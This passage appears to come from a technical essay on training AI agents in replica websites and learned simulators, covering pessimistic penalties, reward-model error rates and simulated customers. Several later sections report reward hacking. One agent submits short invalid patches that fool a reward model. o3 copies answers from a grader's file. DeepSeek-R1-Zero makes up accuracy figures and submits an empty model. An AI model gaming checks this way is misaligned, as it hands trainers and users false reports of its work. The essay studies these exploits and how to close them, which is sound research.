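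The system described there looks for broken links, implausible content, contradictions between pages and tasks that nobody could finish. It repairs what it finds and checks again. After this process 94.8% of tasks were possible. Removing individual parts of the method had these effects on a small agent trained by reinforcement learning:

| Version | Possible tasks | Agent's success on unseen sites |
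|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| Without the check that each task can be finished | 75.6% | 38.5% |
| Without the check on database changes | 93.9% | 48.1% |
| Without partial rewards for progress | 94.8% | 42.6% |

The third row reflects an unusual feature of these sites. Code handles ordinary clicks, but when the agent places an order or updates a profile, a language model proposes the change to the database. A program then rejects any change that breaks the site's rules. Without that program, the share of changes that left the database in an invalid state rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. The sites are therefore partly learned simulators, and their reliability depends on the code that checks the model's changes.

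One repair can also make many tasks usable. In Echoverse's lodging site, a faulty guest-number control prevented many correct bookings from registering. Fixing it raised the share of those bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. After two rounds of such repairs, a model trained on the site scored 38.5% instead of 16.2%. The test tasks also changed between rounds, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference.

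Number and depth don't conflict as much as these projects suggest. Pandya and colleagues themselves found that adding environments kept improving the WebVoyager score after adding recordings had stopped helping. It is probably best to make sure first that tasks are possible and correctly graded, and then to add environments that differ in how they work. The variety can also be limited to one part of an interface. One of Echoverse's two drill collections shows date pickers in 100 different designs, because the agent often failed to choose dates on unfamiliar calendars. Training on this collection and a similar one for search filters raised the agent's score from 34.0% to 57.3% on types of date picker absent from training, and from 29.5% to 34.3% on Online-Mind2Web.

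### Where a working replica is wrong

A replica can run without errors and still misrepresent the service it copies. Suppose a coding agent builds a copy of a package index from screenshots, which don't show that the real index rejects uploads under a version number that has already been used. The copy might accept such an upload and replace the old file, and no rollout in the copy would reveal the mistake.

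The replica gives the same wrong answer every time, so a penalty based on disagreement between predictions cannot detect the mistake. Once somebody notices it, though, a programmer can correct the rule in one place for all later rollouts.

Most of the checks described above would miss a wrong rule that appears consistently throughout an environment. Wang and colleagues' pipeline tests whether the code runs, the checks on the 500 websites look for contradictions within a site, and Echoverse's claims come from its own specification. The Fara-1.5 team used a better test, comparing its replicas with recordings of people using applications, but people who know an application seldom record themselves making beginners' mistakes.

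The harm depends on how the trainer will use the agent. An agent can still learn from an invented shop to check an order before submitting it, and the shop's rules can't be false because it isn't a copy of anything. The problem arises when the replica serves as what Jiang calls a digital twin of one particular service. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between copy and original is much smaller for websites than for robots, as long as the copy faithfully reproduces the site's functions and changes of state. A trainer can't confirm from screenshots that a copy does this.

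They did run one experiment in which they copied websites from WebArena, trained agents only in the copies and tested them on the originals. Scores on the originals rose over successive rounds of training for all three kinds of site reported. But WebArena's sites are themselves replicas that don't change, so this test is easier than one on a commercial website would be.

Several of the projects also tested their agents on real services, none of which the agents had practised on:

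| Training environments and agent | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model, 8 billion parameters | MCP-Universe | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| VeriEnv, Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| VeriEnv, Llama-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| Echoverse, 9 billion parameters | WebVoyager | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Echoverse, 9 billion parameters | Online-Mind2Web | 40.5% | 43.4% |

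(The Echoverse agent used a paid browser service that avoids blocking. With an ordinary browser, it gained 4.7 points on WebVoyager and 7.7 on Online-Mind2Web.)

Every agent improved, so some skill carries over, but the gains are modest. The MCP-Universe percentages fit an increase from 12 to 20 tasks out of 179. The Echoverse agent gained 30.6 points in the replicas but only 3 to 8 on live sites. Pandya and colleagues say the gap arises because their replicas teach agents to make changes to private accounts, while the live benchmarks mostly involve reading public pages. In support of this, adding their replica of a code-hosting site to an earlier training mixture raised the score on live GitHub tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%, though that is probably a difference of two tasks.

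Practice on live sites has so far produced better results than practice on replicas for reading public pages. Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent gained 20 points on Online-Mind2Web from live reinforcement learning, although its starting point and training were different. Replicas are most clearly useful for tasks where live practice isn't acceptable, such as making payments from real accounts or sending messages to real people. The live tests in the table include neither.

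A trainer could test a replica of an email service by training an agent in it, then giving the agent the same tasks on a staging account with the real provider, using fake addresses for all recipients. If the agent did much worse on the real service, its failed attempts would show which of the provider's rules the replica had wrong.

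## Where pessimism is still needed

A staging account can expose a replica's wrong rules, but only if somebody tests the right operation. Pessimism is meant to limit the damage from errors that nobody has found yet. *MOPO*, one of the two pessimistic methods from 2020 introduced earlier, uses this formula:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated error

The trainer applies the penalty at every step of a simulated attempt. The estimated error is a guess at how far the simulator's response could be from the real one, and λ (lambda) sets how much reward the trainer subtracts for a given amount of error.

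### Why the penalty gives a safe estimate

Under certain conditions, an agent's real score is on average at least as high as its penalized score. The proof assumes that the trainer can score every state correctly, so only the predicted transitions can be wrong. It has three steps:

1. The simulator overrates a plan only if, at some point, it moves the agent to a better situation than the real environment would have. The amount of overrating is the difference between what the agent would really go on to earn from the two situations.
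2. That difference can't exceed the distance between the predicted and real responses, multiplied by the most the agent could gain or lose. The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the simulator and the real environment give to any outcome (the total variation distance).
3. If the estimated error is never smaller than this distance, and λ is at least the amount at stake, the penalty removes at least as much reward as the simulator wrongly added.

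Training on the penalized reward therefore raises a floor under the real score.

For a bug-fixing agent whose only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, the amount at stake is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. But the penalties add up over an attempt. With an estimated error of 5% per step, a 20-step attempt loses a whole point, and the proof then guarantees only that the real score is at least zero. This guarantee, like the one for DreamGym, is therefore useful only for short attempts or very accurate simulators.

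*MOReL* uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It treats an action as known only if the trainer can guarantee that the prediction is within a set distance of reality. Any other action ends the simulated attempt in a state called HALT, where the agent receives a low reward from then on. The simulated score, minus an allowance for the smaller errors that the cut-off permits, is also a lower bound on the real score. MOPO's gradual penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar situations, which MOReL's cut-off prevents.

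Neither method can measure the true error in practice. MOPO trains several models, each of which predicts a range of outcomes, and uses the widest range as its estimate of the error. According to the paper, this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, so the trainer has to choose λ by trial. MOReL's working version marks an action as unknown if any two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

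Even so, the penalty helped on simulated robots. MOPO beat MBPO, the unpenalized method it builds on, in 11 of 12 standard tests, although some of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. In another test, the agent had recordings of a simulated cheetah running and had to learn to make it jump. The best recording scored 1,809 on the new task, MBPO scored 2,971 and MOPO scored 4,017, so pessimism doesn't have to keep an agent close to its recordings. But the penalty can also do harm. In the one standard test where MOPO did worse than MBPO, it scored 24 and MBPO scored 56.

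### When the penalty works and when it fails

Suppose an agent has fixed the date bug and must now publish the library. Its simulator was trained on thousands of uploads with the current upload tool but only a few with an older one, which fails for many accounts. The numbers below are invented averages over many such tasks. Each plan counts as a single decision, and λ = 1.

| | Current tool | Older tool |
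|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Estimated error | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Penalized score | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Real score | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Without the penalty, the agent would learn to use the older tool and succeed 55% of the time. With the penalty, it learns to use the current tool and succeeds 78% of the time. The estimated errors are large enough that both real scores are above the penalized ones, as the proof requires.

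A third plan is to upload the repaired library under its old version number. The real index always rejects this, but every upload in the recordings used a new number, and nearly all succeeded. All the models therefore predict a score of 0.95, with an estimated error of only 0.02. The penalized score is 0.93, so the agent chooses this plan and always fails.

A larger λ makes the problem worse. The third plan's lead over the current tool grows from 0.18 at λ = 1 to 0.30 at λ = 5, because the third plan has the smaller estimated error. Its true error is 0.95, so the proof no longer applies.

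In principle, MOReL's definition would count this action as unknown, because nobody can guarantee the prediction for a repeated version number without having seen one. But MOReL's working version would allow the action, because its models' predictions agree. Similarly, Su and colleagues' agent gained little from its selective checks because it was confident in many of its mistakes.

### A reward model that accepts wrong patches

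The proof's assumption about scoring seriously limits its use for software agents. In *SWE-World*, which replaces program execution with predictions, the final score is also predicted. *MOPO* notes that the theory still works if the trainer treats the reward as part of the predicted state, but the error estimate must then also cover errors in the reward.

The SWE-World team tested its larger reward model, with 72 billion parameters, on patches that real tests had graded. Its accuracy was 0.770, its precision 0.780 (the share of accepted patches that were correct) and its recall 0.807 (the share of correct patches that it accepted). The chance that it accepts a wrong patch follows from these three figures. If *p* is the share of patches that are correct, then

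correct patches rejected = (1 − 0.807) × p = 0.193p

wrong patches accepted = 0.807p × (0.220 ÷ 0.780) = 0.228p

Together these are all the model's mistakes, which make up 23% of the patches. So 0.421p = 0.230, and p is about 0.547. For every 1,000 patches, the results are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 441 | 106 | 547 |
| Wrong patches | 124 | 329 | 453 |

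The model accepts 124 of 453 wrong patches, or about 27%. The same calculation gives about 27% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

If these mistakes were random, the agent would probably still learn to prefer correct patches, because a correct patch would earn 0.81 on average and a wrong one 0.27. But if the model always accepted one recognizable kind of wrong patch, an agent that wrote only that kind would score 1.00, more than the 0.81 of an agent that fixed every bug. The average error rate on ordinary patches is therefore a poor guide to how far an agent can exploit the model.

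The team saw this kind of exploitation in a comparison run where the reward model gave its verdict on a patch without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts became drastically shorter. It had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the reward model accepted. The main training run used a 32-billion-parameter reward model that reasons about the patch before giving a verdict. In that run, the attempts shortened only gently while the reward rose.

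A reward model that doesn't reason can be weak. In a separate test, the team trained versions with and without reasoning on 4,000 examples. The version with reasoning was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the other. If this test had the same mix of patches as the one above, accepting every patch would have been right 55% of the time.

Reasoning made little difference to the transition model, raising the share of bugs that an agent solved with predicted program output from 55.2% to 56.0%, or four tasks out of 500. The team's explanation is that an agent can recover from a slightly wrong error message by investigating further, whereas misreading one test can make a failure count as a success. For a simulator of this kind, a trainer with limited effort to put into safeguards should probably start with the reward model.

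### Exploiting a simulated customer

Some tasks involve people, whom a container can't provide. An agent that handles refunds, for example, has to talk to customers, so trainers usually have a language model play the customer.

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) made everything else in such tasks real. They built more than 2,000 small business environments, each with a working database that rejects any change that breaks the company's rules. At the end of an attempt, a program compares the database with the correct final state, so the agent can't earn full marks through persuasive conversation alone.

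They then trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the customer's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, to 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. The agent trained with the more predictable customer earned higher training rewards and improved faster.

The agent trained with the less varied customer lost its advantage when GPT-4.1 played the customer. On retail tasks, its score with GPT-4.1 peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although its score with the customer from training stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied customer stayed stable or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually outperformed the other agent.

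Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent had learned phrases that made the customer give extra hints or more favourable replies. The scores alone can't show whether it did this or got used to one customer's way of talking. Either way, the exact database checks didn't prevent the problem, because the agent could get the records right with help that another customer wouldn't give.

Simulated customers also tend to be too cooperative. Agents succeeded much less often with a user model trained on 384,000 real conversations than with GPT-4o playing the user, according to the survey by Li and colleagues.

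Testing the agent with a second customer model during training would have exposed the decline in the first run. The trainer could have stopped at step 700 and kept that version. This requires some extra attempts but no estimate of the simulator's error.

### What trainers use instead of a penalty

Language-model simulators have several safeguards, most of which either make errors less common or make them harder to exploit:

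| Safeguard | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before scoring | *SWE-World*'s reward model | Mistakes for which the model finds a convincing argument |
| Grounding in real data | DynaWeb mixes recorded attempts with imagined ones | Actions absent from the recordings |
| Filtering | *SWE-World* discards timeouts, invalid tool use and rejected patches from its fine-tuning data | Wrong patches that the reward model accepts |
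| Varied simulators | Zeng and colleagues' high-temperature customer | Mistakes common to every variation |
| Structured state | Agent World Model stores each service's data in a database | Wrong rules in the program |

None of these subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. According to the survey, keeping a free-form simulator accurate as the agent explores is still an open problem. For training, the survey describes connecting the simulator to structured data or restricting its output, but doesn't mention an uncertainty penalty. This suggests that such penalties aren't standard practice, though someone may have tried one with a language-model simulator. The Illinois and Amazon team's method is the closest described so far, but it corrects the average error rather than penalizing individual uncertain predictions.

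Robotics researchers use the formal penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's approach with PPO to train real robots from recorded data. A robot's state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles, so it is simple to measure how much two predictions differ. This is harder with text, because two error messages can mean the same thing in different words, and two nearly identical web pages can differ in the one product the agent needs.

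Cost is another obstacle to penalizing the transition model. Under the assumptions used for software repair, predicting the program output for one attempt costs about 3 cents, so five transition models would cost about 15 cents, compared with about 1 cent for a real sandbox. Five predictions of the final verdict would cost 2 cents in total, and yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, so a penalty on the reward model is more practical. Running the real tests is still cheaper wherever a container exists.

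SWE-World already samples three verdicts from its reward model when choosing among finished attempts, and averages them. Two acceptances and one rejection give a score of 0.67. A pessimistic trainer would also subtract a penalty for the disagreement. But all three verdicts come from the same model, so an exploit that reliably works on it gets three acceptances and no penalty. The exploit would be less likely to work on several separately trained models, unless they had learned the same mistake from the same data.

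Because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, a penalty that is equal for all eight attempts has no effect. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can greatly magnify small differences. If the reward model accepts all eight attempts and one has a penalty 0.01 larger than the rest, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it alone had failed. A trainer who adds a penalty to GRPO should therefore limit or remove this scaling.

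### Correct output and wrong scores

Real execution removes transition errors, because the agent sees what its commands did, but scoring errors remain, because a scoring program can run exactly as written and still check the wrong thing.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents exploit such errors. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek worked in real sandboxes without network access, on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Each task had an honest solution, but the sandbox also offered shortcuts. One program recorded every command and file access, and another recomputed the correct results outside the sandbox.

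In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50 MB log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It listed the files in the task folder, found one that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. The answers were correct, so a trainer who scored only the answers would have given it full marks. When Thaman removed the grader's file from the sandbox, the same model solved the task honestly.

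In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions and saw that the program only looked for a model file and plausible numbers, so it made up the numbers and submitted an empty file. Every command worked as it should and the submission passed the visible checks, so only the hidden recomputation exposed the made-up numbers.

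Models used such exploits in anywhere from 0% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's pretraining but had much less reinforcement learning, used them in 0.6%. This fits the idea that training on scores encourages exploits, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, too few to rule out occasional exploits by a model with a 0% rate.

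The DeepSeek agents mentioned earlier, which looked for answers on outside servers, behaved in much the same way.

A penalty for simulator error would not help here, as with the Amazon agent that bypassed its tests. The remedy is to close the loopholes. In Thaman's tests, measures such as hiding the grader's files reduced exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

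### What pessimism is for in each environment

In a real sandbox with real tests, the trainer doesn't need pessimism about transitions. Pessimism becomes useful again if a learned judge scores the work, for instance because a project has no usable tests. A cut-off like MOReL's can also help with known loopholes. If the agent reads the grader's files, for example, the trainer can end the attempt and give it the lowest score, because a passing test no longer shows that the agent solved the task.

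An *executable replica* needs a different kind of pessimism because it makes the same errors every time, so repeated runs show no disagreement. Comparing several independently written replicas might not help either. If they were all written from screenshots that don't show a rule, they could all lack that rule.

The trainer can base the uncertainty on evidence instead of disagreement. For each operation, such as uploading, deleting or renaming a package, the trainer would record whether anyone has compared the replica with the real service, and under what conditions. It would give less weight to tasks that depend on unchecked operations, or leave those tasks out until the operations had been checked. This approach is close to MOReL's formal definition of what is known, and it matters mainly when the agent will later use that particular service.

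Pessimism is most necessary with learned simulators, because both their transitions and their scores can be wrong. Longer attempts and more training steps increase the need, since they give the agent more chances to find mistakes. The need is greatest for slow operations and services that nobody can copy, where a learned simulator is most useful and real results are hardest to get. A penalty based on disagreement between models can help with unfamiliar actions there. But the trainer also has to check some predictions that look certain against real results, because disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. If a trainer can get real results for 10% of attempts, choosing some of those attempts at random would catch errors that would be missed by checking only uncertain predictions.

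In a *live environment*, the website's responses are real, but the score often comes from a language-model judge. Yang and colleagues' agent learned to exploit a weak judge on live sites, so pessimism about scores is as relevant there as in a simulator. A trainer could count an attempt as successful only if two different judges accept it, though this would also reject some good work.

Agents in live environments also need to be cautious before taking irreversible actions, even when their actions are scored perfectly. Before an agent sends a payment, it can only predict what will happen, because it can't try the payment first. If the recipient's details look unusual, a pessimistic agent would protect the user's money by valuing the payment below its expected benefit and asking the user to confirm it.
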